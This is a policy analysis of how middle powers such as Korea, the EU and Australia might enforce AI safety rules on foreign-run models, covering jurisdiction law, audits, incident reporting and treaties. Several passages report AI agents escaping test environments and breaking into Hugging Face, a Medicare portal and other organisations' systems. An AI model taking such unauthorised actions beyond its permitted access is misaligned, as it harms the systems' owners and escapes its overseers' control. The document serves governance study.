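# Whether middle powers can enforce AI safety rules on models run in foreign jurisdictions

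## What it means to enforce a rule on a model run abroad

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. When someone in Seoul or São Paulo sends a question to such a model, the request often goes to a data centre abroad, where a computer runs the model (a step called inference) and sends back the answer. Governments outside the two countries have begun to write safety rules for these models run abroad. To enforce a rule, a government must be able to compel somebody to obey it or punish somebody who refuses. But the company, its engineers, its computers and its records may all be in a country where that government's police and courts have no power.

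### Middle powers

A middle power in AI is a state or bloc with a sizeable market or regional influence but no frontier developer, meaning no company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Brazil and India are typical examples. The term comes from international relations, where scholars have never agreed on its definition, and writers on AI also use it in different ways. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* defines middle powers as nations with significant institutional and industrial capacity that cannot develop frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies states by their place in the AI economy, and so includes Kenya, Nigeria and Chile. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral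 AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than frontier developers use.

For questions of enforcement, the European Union belongs with the middle powers. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats it as separate from the middle powers, whose problem is concentrated private power largely in foreign hands. The EU has that problem too. It has a larger market to bargain with, but no frontier developer's headquarters to search.

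A middle power can tax a foreign company's sales on its own territory and regulate a subsidiary there. Schwab and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they describe such a state as governing models built "by companies it cannot license or tax". It helps to consider separately each thing a state might control.

| Target | Where it usually is | What holding it would give |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its home state, whose courts and police can reach it directly | Power to order disclosure, changes or a stop |
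| Its staff | Mostly the home state, with some in local offices | Testimony and explanations |
| The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, unless the developer publishes them | The ability to run, test or delete that copy of the model |
| The servers | Data centres, often abroad | Physical control over whether that copy runs |
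| The logs | With the developer or its cloud company | Evidence of what the model did |
| The local affiliate | Inside the regulating state, if there is one | Somebody to serve with papers and to fine |
| The users | Inside the regulating state | Control over who may use the model, and how |
| The revenue | Payments from local customers to the developer | Money to withhold or seize |

A middle power can usually reach the company's local affiliate, users and revenue. This gives the government leverage, but not the information an auditor needs or a way to turn the model off. The leverage works only if the company would rather comply than lose money or customers.

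A foreign developer's staff are sometimes within a country's reach, because people travel. In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, after the company's software broke into Australian government websites. The officer came to Sydney for the hearing, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

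### An audit, an incident report and a shutdown

An audit is an independent check on a developer's safety and security. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that a serious audit draws on the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allots its computing power, governance documents, and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, because a system can do harm without reaching a customer. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

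A state can do some auditing from home with only a paid account. To measure how much, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the size of these networks, the number of queries they could send and how deeply they could see into a model. Extra queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the model's inner layers was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to some other input as the real one.

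Both tests used small models that the researchers built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. The general pattern still matters to a middle power. A remote auditor can measure some kinds of behaviour fairly well if the developer is honest, but would struggle to find out whether the developer is being honest.

Access to a developer's offices does not guarantee a full investigation either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

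Some audits have to happen before release, when auditors can't simply open an account. In spring 2026 Anthropic, another US developer, limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Governments needed Anthropic's consent to examine it. By early June, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), US agencies had access, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model and published its results, and the EU had been offered access after talks with the company. Most other governments had neither access nor an offer of it.

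An incident report gives a regulator the facts of a serious failure or near failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the report identify the exact version of the model and of the system around it, and cover the data and feedback that shaped the model. In severe cases, investigators might also need to re-run the event with the same version and software environment. The developer holds most, and often all, of this. Regulators can ask for much less in a first notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts frameworks that seek detailed causal information from the outset with the European Commission's approach, which begins with what went wrong and the likely cause and leaves the root cause to a final report. A state with little hold over the developer has good reason to prefer the Commission's approach, because even an early notice with few details is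 enough for the state to start checking its own systems.

Australia's experience shows how much a victim depends on the developer to learn of a breach. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicines spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The timeline in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) shows that OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the government. The prime minister said the notice went to a generic public email address, according to Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*.

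Two details in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) matter for any reporting rule: OpenAI found the Australian breach only because it was reviewing its earlier tests after the Hugging Face breach, and it decided that a further Australian incident fell below its own threshold for disclosure. The company has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach triggered no mandatory report under California's SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk arising outside an evaluation.

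Shutdown can mean two things. A state may want a model to stop running altogether, which requires control of every server that holds a copy of the weights. Or it may want the model to stop answering people on its territory, which requires control of accounts, network connections or payments and leaves the model running elsewhere. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty techniques for monitoring, verifying and restricting models at the point of inference, and found that fifteen already use commercial technology in production. Cloud companies are the natural intermediaries for many of these techniques because they keep the records and can cut off a customer. Ansari also found that the techniques resist circumvention when the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have modest skills, but that none is adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

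### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three kinds of jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert 2021) takes the definitions from an influential American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use power to compel compliance. Different limits apply to each. Brazil's legislature might require a Californian company to report incidents, and a Brazilian court might find the company in breach, but neither would entitle a Brazilian inspector to search the company's files in San Francisco.

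The classic authority is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The *Lotus*, a French steamer, had collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try its officers for a collision at sea.

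The Court found no rule of international law against the prosecution. Lawyers have quoted two propositions from its reasoning ever since. Unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Within its own territory, though, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and its courts to events abroad. Turkey could try the officer because he was in Turkey. The judges split six to six and the president's casting vote decided the case, although the American judge's *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* objected only to the case's connection with one article of the Turkish penal code.

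The ban on acting in another state's territory remains firm. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a handbook for judges, describes how it applies to the United States. American authorities may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even where the court had jurisdiction over the case. Police may investigate or make arrests in another country only with that country's consent. A middle power would likewise need American consent to search a data centre in Virginia.

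States have made full use of their freedom to legislate. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The American judge Learned Hand called the idea "settled law" in a 1945 competition case. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to extend their laws beyond their borders. However, only a few states treat effects as a separate legal ground. In a case against the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice considered a qualified version of the doctrine, which asks whether conduct abroad had foreseeable, substantial and immediate effects in Europe. *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, Antitrust, and the EU Intel* (Fox, 2019) argues that the court went further and reached conduct that was merely ancillary.

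Ryngaert points out that the law requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, but nobody has defined how strong the connection must be. A chatbot that answers many Brazilians every day would meet almost any standard, but a model that a laboratory runs only on its own premises may have no effect in Brazil until something goes wrong.

The doctrine also does not bring the wrongdoer within the state's reach. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that a state may punish someone who causes harm from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power", in a passage that the American Society of International Law reproduces. One answer is to make compliance a condition of selling in the state's market, so that companies that want to sell there have a reason to comply. *The Mirage of Territoriality* (Blažo, 2025) traces how the EU moved from the effects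 doctrine in competition law towards conditions on access to its market.

### Five cases for testing each legal channel

How useful each of these powers is depends on where a model runs and who holds its weights. Five situations cover most cases.

The most familiar case is a closed US model served from the United States. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface. It has users, revenue and often an affiliate in the regulating state, but everything an auditor would want to inspect is in the United States.

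Suppose the developer serves the same model from a data centre inside the regulating state. Facilities like the Stargate complex, which was under construction in Abu Dhabi when Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) appeared, could make this common. Local police can then reach the building and could, if necessary, cut the power. But the training records, the engineers who understand them and other copies of the model are still in the United States.

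A closed Chinese service looks the same to a user, but CERRE describes private firms in China as effectively subordinated to state objectives. If the company resists a demand, a middle power may therefore have to negotiate with Beijing, and any arrangements it has with Washington would not help.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. This makes it much easier for an auditor to examine the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues, for example, studied the inner layers of four open-weight language models when they tested methods of detecting lies. An outsider cannot do this with a closed model unless its developer agrees. Auditors still have to go to the developer for access to training records and staff. Shutting down an open-weight model is also far harder, because no single company controls all the copies.

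The last case is an unreleased model that a laboratory abroad uses only internally. It has no outside users, earns no revenue from customers and does not run on local servers. OpenAI was testing such a model when its agent entered the Medicare portal, and this was not an isolated incident. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its capability testing had produced nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs (cited in Schwab et al.). Australia could have threatened OpenAI's other business in the country, but it could not have withdrawn permission to sell the model that broke in, because OpenAI was not selling it.

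## Laws that claim authority over foreign developers

A middle power can write safety duties for a developer in California without anyone's permission. The statute has to name some connection between the developer and the country, and it binds only developers with that connection. Legislatures have mostly relied on whether a developer offers its models in the local market, has local users, or causes effects in the country.

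### What brings a developer under the law

Article 2 of the EU AI Act of 2024 covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model or system and offers it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free. The Act also covers AI systems, the products that companies build on models, and applies to foreign providers and deployers of these systems "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A company in Singapore that uses AI to score job applicants for a client in Lyon therefore falls under the Act even if it has never sold its software in Europe.

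This wording works for commercial services and treats American and Chinese chatbots alike, but it works poorly for unreleased models. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. If an agent escapes from a laboratory test and enters a live government system, it is hard to say whether the exemption applies.

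South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, relies more on effects. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets in Korea, so a regulator would not have to prove a formal launch there. But Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, notes that "users" in the Act are those who receive AI products or services. If a foreign AI agent broke into a ministry's portal, the ministry would have received no service from the developer, and the portal is not a market. After an incident like the one at Medicare, the developer could therefore argue that the Act did not apply.

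A broader effects clause would close that gap. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested that a planned UK law should apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Such a clause could cover a model used only inside the laboratory, if the harm was foreseeable. The UK would normally rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and keep its own powers for emergencies. The idea remains a proposal, as the UK had no general AI statute when Schwab and colleagues closed their survey on 30 July 2026.

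Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 1 refers to the management of "artificial intelligence activities in Vietnam", in the English text published by Viet Nam News (*Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*). That wording alone does not settle whether answering a user in Hanoi from a server in Oregon counts as an activity in Vietnam. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) found that many of the law's terms resemble the EU's and that the government still has to clarify some vague points. Most companies with existing systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance.

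Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, but the Chamber of Deputies had not passed it by the end of July 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, the bill would require providers to report serious incidents but would let sectoral authorities set the deadline.

### Thresholds and local representatives

The EU and Korea reserve their heaviest duties for the largest models to avoid demanding safety paperwork from every foreign app maker. Both measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

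| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with the country | Placing the model on the EU market | Effects on users or markets in Korea |
| Training compute for the extra safety duties | 10²⁵ operations, a presumption that the developer can rebut | 10²⁶ operations, together with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on life, safety or rights |
| Who must appoint a representative | Non-EU providers of general-purpose models, except openly licensed models without systemic risk | Foreign companies with no Korean office that exceed any one of several size limits |
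| Main tasks of the representative | Keep technical documents and answer the regulator | Submit safety results and handle applications to the ministry |

A developer whose model falls between the two compute thresholds has extra duties in Europe but not in Korea. Park reports that no Korean model had reached the Korean threshold, while projections put a few American models above it. For now, Korea's safety duty is therefore likely to apply only to foreign companies. Developers that train equally capable models with less computing power than the threshold are exempt.

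Article 32 of the Korean law requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It does not provide for an outside auditor to check those results.

The local representative is meant to give officials someone to write to. Under Article 54 of the EU Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint one in writing before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, provides it on a reasoned request and cooperates with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The rule applies regardless of the developer's revenue or number of users.

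*South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US International Trade Administration guide for exporters, lists Korea's size thresholds. A foreign company without a Korean address or office needs a representative if its total revenue in the previous year reached one trillion won ($662 million), its AI services revenue reached 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or it averaged a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. The requirement may also apply to a smaller company that has already paid a fine for defying the ministry's orders.

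According to the legal publisher Chambers, the Korean representative's tasks include submitting the safety results for the largest systems and applying for a ruling on whether a product counts as "high-impact", the Act's category for uses such as hiring, medical devices and energy supply. If the representative breaks the rules, Korean law treats the breach as the foreign company's own. This stops a developer from blaming its agent, but the regulator must still pursue a company abroad.

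A local representative makes it easier for a regulator to get the paperwork for an audit. But the representative may be a law firm that has never seen the model's code, and it cannot let an inspector query the weights, order an engineer to explain a training run, or switch anything off. Under the EU rule, a representative that has reason to believe the developer is breaking its obligations must also end the mandate and tell the AI Office why, which warns the regulator but leaves it without a local contact when it most needs one.

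Korea's penalties are also small. Park puts the maximum administrative fine at 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.003 percent of the total revenue at which a foreign company must appoint a representative. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which would be a heavier penalty. But it has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate and fine only in exceptional cases such as loss of life. The Act's first year therefore offers little evidence about how it works against an unwilling developer.

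The ministry has also narrowed the group it can hold accountable within Korea. Park gives the example of a hiring company that buys recruitment software. Under the EU Act, the company is a deployer and has duties towards job applicants. The Korean ministry's guideline treats it as a user whom the developer and any reseller must protect. This spares Korean businesses a burden, but it also frees a company in Korea from those duties when the developer may be abroad.

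### How much of this is binding

Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of middle powers, covering the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, among them Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Korea, Taiwan and the UK. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They included any law, guideline, strategy or bill that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, or that addressed risks specific to such models.

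The team extracted each document's sections on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Each section normally became one record, which listed the document's legal force, the wording of the duty and the party it applied to. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, the team recorded that too. A language model helped with most of the extraction, but a researcher checked every record against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

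The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Of these provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU accounts for 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil for 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. The binding provisions often apply to someone other than a model developer. The UK's twelve are all in its online-safety and criminal statutes, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Switzerland has one qualifying document, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the reach of the EU Act.

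Binding rules are especially rare for audits. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Their discussion conflicts with this conclusion by counting Article 30 of Korea's Act as a binding duty on developers. The official English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) titles that article "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". Supporting certification does not oblige developers to undergo it, so the conclusion seems sounder than the count. Article 32 of the Act does require developers to assess their own risks.

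Incident reporting follows the same pattern. The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, but outside the EU no binding rule in force required developers to report a serious incident. Korea's nearest equivalent was voluntary guidance for financial companies, although the ministry was consulting on a rule for operators of the largest systems. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a body to evaluate models, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings, using its powers to investigate and restrict a model.

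These numbers should be read with caution because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU Act, which helps the EU score well, and used a non-random sample. They also left out defence, national security and court decisions. Each section of a statute normally counts as one record, so a long statute can count for more than a short one with stronger duties.

The larger problem is that a survey of legal texts can understate or overstate enforcement. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding provision in the survey. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores central bank guidance risks its licence. Korea's duties, by contrast, counted as binding in a year when the ministry had largely suspended investigations and fines. On paper, a duty on a laboratory in San Francisco can have the same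 legal force as a duty on a bank in Seoul, but the survey does not measure whether a developer abroad would answer a demand, whether anybody files the required reports, or whether an authority has the staff to read them.

### Foreign AI companies in court

Some of the clearest evidence on how judges treat foreign developers comes from copyright suits brought by publishers and a photo agency. In these suits, the developers raised objections that they could also raise against a safety rule.

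In Ontario, news publishers including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the Canadian Press sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract. OpenAI answered that it was not in Ontario, did no business there, and had collected web content and trained its models elsewhere. It wanted an American court to hear the dispute, according to Castanet's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*. Canadian courts look for a "real and substantial connection" between a case and the province. On 7 November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. Six OpenAI companies must now defend themselves there, according to *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)* by Lenczner Slaght, the publishers' law firm.

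The judge did not decide whether the copyright claims fall within the territorial scope of Canada's Copyright Act, as the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) points out. The publishers have won the right to argue their case in Ontario, but they could still lose it because the copying happened in another country.

The Delhi High Court dealt with a similar objection in a suit against OpenAI by ANI, one of India's main news agencies. OpenAI argued that it had not trained its models in India and that its servers were abroad. Justice Amit Bansal rejected the argument on 24 July 2026. According to Chambers, he looked to the alleged effects of the disputed activity. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on how territorial jurisdiction applies to AI training across borders.

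The judge then refused ANI's request for a temporary injunction, the only part of its application that would have had a practical effect. He provisionally held that the training fell under India's fair dealing exception, which permits some uses of copyrighted works, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT's answers infringed its copyright. The main suit continues.

In London, by contrast, the photo agency Getty Images could sue a developer within the court's reach, because Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, is registered in the UK. But Getty accepted before the end of the case that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that Getty abandoned its main claims about training.

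Getty's remaining, narrower claim was that Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", meaning the model itself. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim in the High Court of England and Wales on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images -v- Stability AI*). She found that the weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Getty won a limited victory on trade marks, and Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending.

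The London case shows that authority over a company does not help enforce a safety law if the law covers only acts inside the country and the company trained its model elsewhere. The EU and Korea avoid this problem because the duties in their laws depend on where a developer offers its model or where the effects fall. A regulator can then ask how the developer trained the model without showing that any training took place locally.

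### From a judgment to compliance

The Ontario and Delhi rulings establish that a court may hear a case, but any records, servers or weights held abroad stay there. A developer that wants to defend itself will usually have to produce relevant documents. If it refuses, the court may strike out its defence and enter judgment against it. To collect damages locally, the winner needs local assets, such as money in a bank account. If there are none, it has to go abroad to collect, as several European regulators found after fining Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company.

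Orders that require a developer to do something are even harder to enforce. According to the law firm CMS, ANI wanted OpenAI to stop storing and using its articles, and wanted ChatGPT's access to its published work disabled. OpenAI replied that deleting the training data would break American law, which required it to keep the data as evidence in pending litigation. BestMediaInfo's *ANI copyright row* reports that the company cited its dispute with the New York Times. The judge refused the injunction, so it is unknown which country's law OpenAI would have followed. A company facing such a conflict has an obvious reason to obey the court with power over its executives and data centres.

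An order to stop serving Indian users would cause less conflict, since OpenAI could comply without destroying anything in the United States. An audit order looks more like the demand to delete the data, because an American judge may already have given instructions about some of the records an auditor needs. If OpenAI refused to hand them over, an Indian court could punish its Indian business but would still not have the records.

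## Mutual legal assistance treaties

Under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), each country agrees to collect records and other evidence for the other's criminal cases on request, subject to a list of exceptions. The country that receives the request uses its own police and courts, so foreign investigators never exercise power on its territory.

Suppose someone breaks into a Seoul hospital's network. Police arrest a suspect and find from his laptop that he wrote the attack code with a closed American model running on servers in the United States. They want the developer to provide the suspect's account data (name, payment details and network addresses), his prompts and the model's answers, and logs of when the model ran and which tools it used.

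### One request, from Seoul to the developer and back

The investigator first drafts a request that describes the crime, identifies the account and explains how the records would help prove the case. The evidence required depends on the type of record. Under the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, prosecutors can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. A judge grants a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. The Act predates modern AI chatbots, but a careful prosecutor would seek a warrant for prompts and answers. In a discussion recorded by the Council of the European Union (2025), practitioners warned that providers outside the EU may require a domestic warrant even for data other than content.

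The hardest part of drafting the request is naming a particular account, which the police can do here because the laptop links the suspect to one. If they knew only that the attack code looked machine-written, they could not name an account and the request would probably fail.

The draft then goes to the central authority, the office each country designates to send and receive requests. In South Korea this is the Ministry of Justice. US Department of Justice guidance requires foreign prosecutors to send treaty requests through their central authority, which checks the draft, has it translated and sends it on. A backlog can build up before requests leave the country. In 2023–24, Australian officials finalised 240 of 561 outgoing requests and 315 of 927 incoming ones, according to the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, which cites the Australian Attorney-General's annual report. These totals cover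 every kind of criminal assistance and do not show how long any single request waited.

The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs in Washington reviews the request. One test is dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Officials judge this by what the suspect did, even if the two countries name the offence differently. Hacking a hospital easily meets the test. Treaties differ on when the test applies, and some require it only for searches and other coercive measures.

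Treaties usually also let a country refuse a request if helping would harm its security or other essential interests. A country might well refuse on this ground to share details of how a frontier model finds flaws in software, though it would rarely do so for a suspect's chat history. Free speech protections are another obstacle. The United States would be unlikely to help South Korea investigate someone for insulting a politician, for example, if the US Constitution protected the insult.

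This office is also a bottleneck. The Department of Justice (2024) told Congress that the office had received no extra personnel and had moved staff from other work to CLOUD Act agreements, which let some partners send orders directly to providers. Two years later, the Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* said that the office "cannot keep up" with demand. It also warned that the administration's campaign against transnational criminal organisations was adding work and could slow responses to foreign partners. The office can still handle a large case when it is important enough. It executed dozens of requests from France, covering more than 175 electronic accounts, during the hunt for a drug baron whose associates had killed two officials while freeing him.

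If the office approves the request, a federal prosecutor takes it to court. Section 3512 of the federal criminal code, which the U.S. Congress added to speed up foreign requests, allows a judge to issue whatever orders are needed to execute it. A search warrant requires that the conduct be punishable in the United States by more than a year in prison. If the judge finds the facts insufficient, the questions go back to Seoul through both central authorities, and the answers return the same way.

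The developer then searches its systems and hands over what it still has, unless it contests the order. American officials may remove anything the warrant does not cover before sending the material to Seoul. Many US treaties restrict the use of evidence to the purpose stated in the request, so the Korean police might need American consent before passing the logs to the ministry that supervises AI safety.

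### How long it takes

The best-known estimate is that a mutual legal assistance request takes ten months on average, with some taking considerably longer. It comes from *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), a report by the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, which Barack Obama set up after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The R Street Institute (2018) quotes the figure and attributes the delay to a lack of resources and general inefficiency. An official British review of surveillance powers from about 2015 reported, in a chapter titled *Service Providers*, that a request to the United States typically took nine months.

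More recent evidence shows little sign of improvement. Practitioners in the Council's record reported delays of several months to more than a year. These are all officials' estimates, and nobody seems to have consistently tracked delays for the same kind of request over time.

Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) surveyed judges and prosecutors about their cases in 2024. Asked for their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, 73 percent of the EU respondents named the length of the procedure, 38 percent named slow replies in urgent cases, and 37 percent named partial replies. Fewer named drafting the request (14 percent) or American free-speech objections (6 percent).

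Providers also delete records during the delay, so evidence is lost. In the survey, 41 percent of the EU respondents had found that data was already gone when they asked a foreign provider for it. Another 43 percent had made no such request that year, so the share among those who had was about 72 percent.

Europol and Eurojust also received 22 responses from outside the EU, including from Canada and the UK. Nearly all these respondents relied mainly on legal assistance requests to get data from abroad. The sample is tiny and includes nobody from Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea or Australia.

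Police can ask the provider to preserve records while they prepare the full request. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, keep contact points open around the clock for this purpose. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act provides for 90 days of preservation, which can be extended by another 90. Even the full 180 days is much shorter than ten months. Preservation also covers only records that still exist when the police ask.

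In an AI incident, this wait would come on top of the time the victim takes to learn of the incident. If Australian police had sent a request on the day OpenAI reported the Medicare breach and the request took ten months, they would receive the logs in July 2027, more than a year after the breach. By then the developer could have retired the model.

### The same request to a Chinese service

South Korea also has a treaty with China, so if the hospital's attacker had used a Chinese service run from China, the Korean ministry would send the request to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing. The Chinese ministry would pass it to the responsible authority, such as the police.

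The company could not speed things up by volunteering the data. China's 2018 law on international criminal assistance forbids anyone in the country to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without the government's approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 similarly bans giving data stored in China to any foreign court or law-enforcement body that requests it.

On paper, China's grounds for refusal resemble the American ones. It may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under Chinese law or if assistance would harm its sovereignty, security or public interests. But in the United States, a judge outside the executive branch applies a published test before the company has to hand over a suspect's prompts, while in China the party-state controls both the legal and the political decision. The state of relations with Beijing may therefore matter more than how well the request is drafted. A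 request about an ordinary fraudster might succeed, but one about hackers with suspected links to Chinese intelligence almost certainly would not.

The request may have to go to a country other than the developer's. If a company in Singapore hosts a Chinese open-weight model and keeps the logs, Korean police need help from Singapore. If the host is in Seoul, an ordinary Korean warrant is enough. If the attacker ran the model on his own computer, no provider has any logs, and the police have to rely on the machine they seized.

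### Audits, incident reports and shutdowns

The request from Seoul has a good chance of success because it asks for specific records about one person's past acts. A safety audit is much broader and usually takes place before any crime, so American officials would treat a request for one as a speculative search for evidence. Once a crime had occurred, a treaty could provide at most a small part of an audit, such as witness testimony. The Department of Justice arranged for key witnesses to appear in person at a Swedish terrorism trial, and an engineer could in principle explain to a Korean court how a model had helped an attacker.

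Treaties also do little to help police learn about an incident, because they must already know about it before they can request evidence. Treaties are more useful after a developer has sent a short first notice. Police could then use a criminal request to obtain the logs and the exact model version, which a regulator would otherwise hope to find in the final report.

The assistance listed in the department's guidance includes immobilising and forfeiting the instruments of a crime, so an American court might seize a server that the attacker had rented. But the court is very unlikely to treat a commercial model with millions of lawful users as an instrument of the attacker's crime, and a foreign safety order to shut the model down is not evidence-gathering.

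Treaties work better against a developer's customer than against the developer. Hacking offences normally require that a person intended to gain access without permission, and in the Medicare case the intruder was OpenAI's own AI agent. Unless Australian police had reason to think that somebody at OpenAI meant the agent to break in, or knew that it would, they would struggle to show probable cause or satisfy dual criminality. Treaty requests may be least suitable for the most serious laboratory accidents.

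### Regulators without a criminal case

Section 3512 applies to requests in criminal investigations, prosecutions and related proceedings, but most AI safety regulators are civil bodies that issue administrative orders and fines. The section defines a foreign authority as a court, a body that investigates or prosecutes crimes, or an office designated to make requests under a criminal assistance treaty. A ministry checking a developer's risk assessment does not meet this definition.

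The EU's 2003 mutual legal assistance agreement with the United States is slightly broader, because it also covers administrative authorities that investigate conduct with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors. It excludes cases in which the authority expects neither prosecution nor referral. The AI Act punishes developers with administrative fines, so the agreement would not normally cover a routine inquiry by the European AI Office.

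The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 is a possible alternative to these treaties. It allows a court in one member country to send a letter of request asking authorities in another to take testimony or collect documents. But it covers only "civil or commercial matters", and countries disagree about whether a public regulator's case is one. The request must also come from a judicial authority and seek evidence for court proceedings that have begun or are being contemplated, which a regulator does not have when it wants to find out whether a model is safe.

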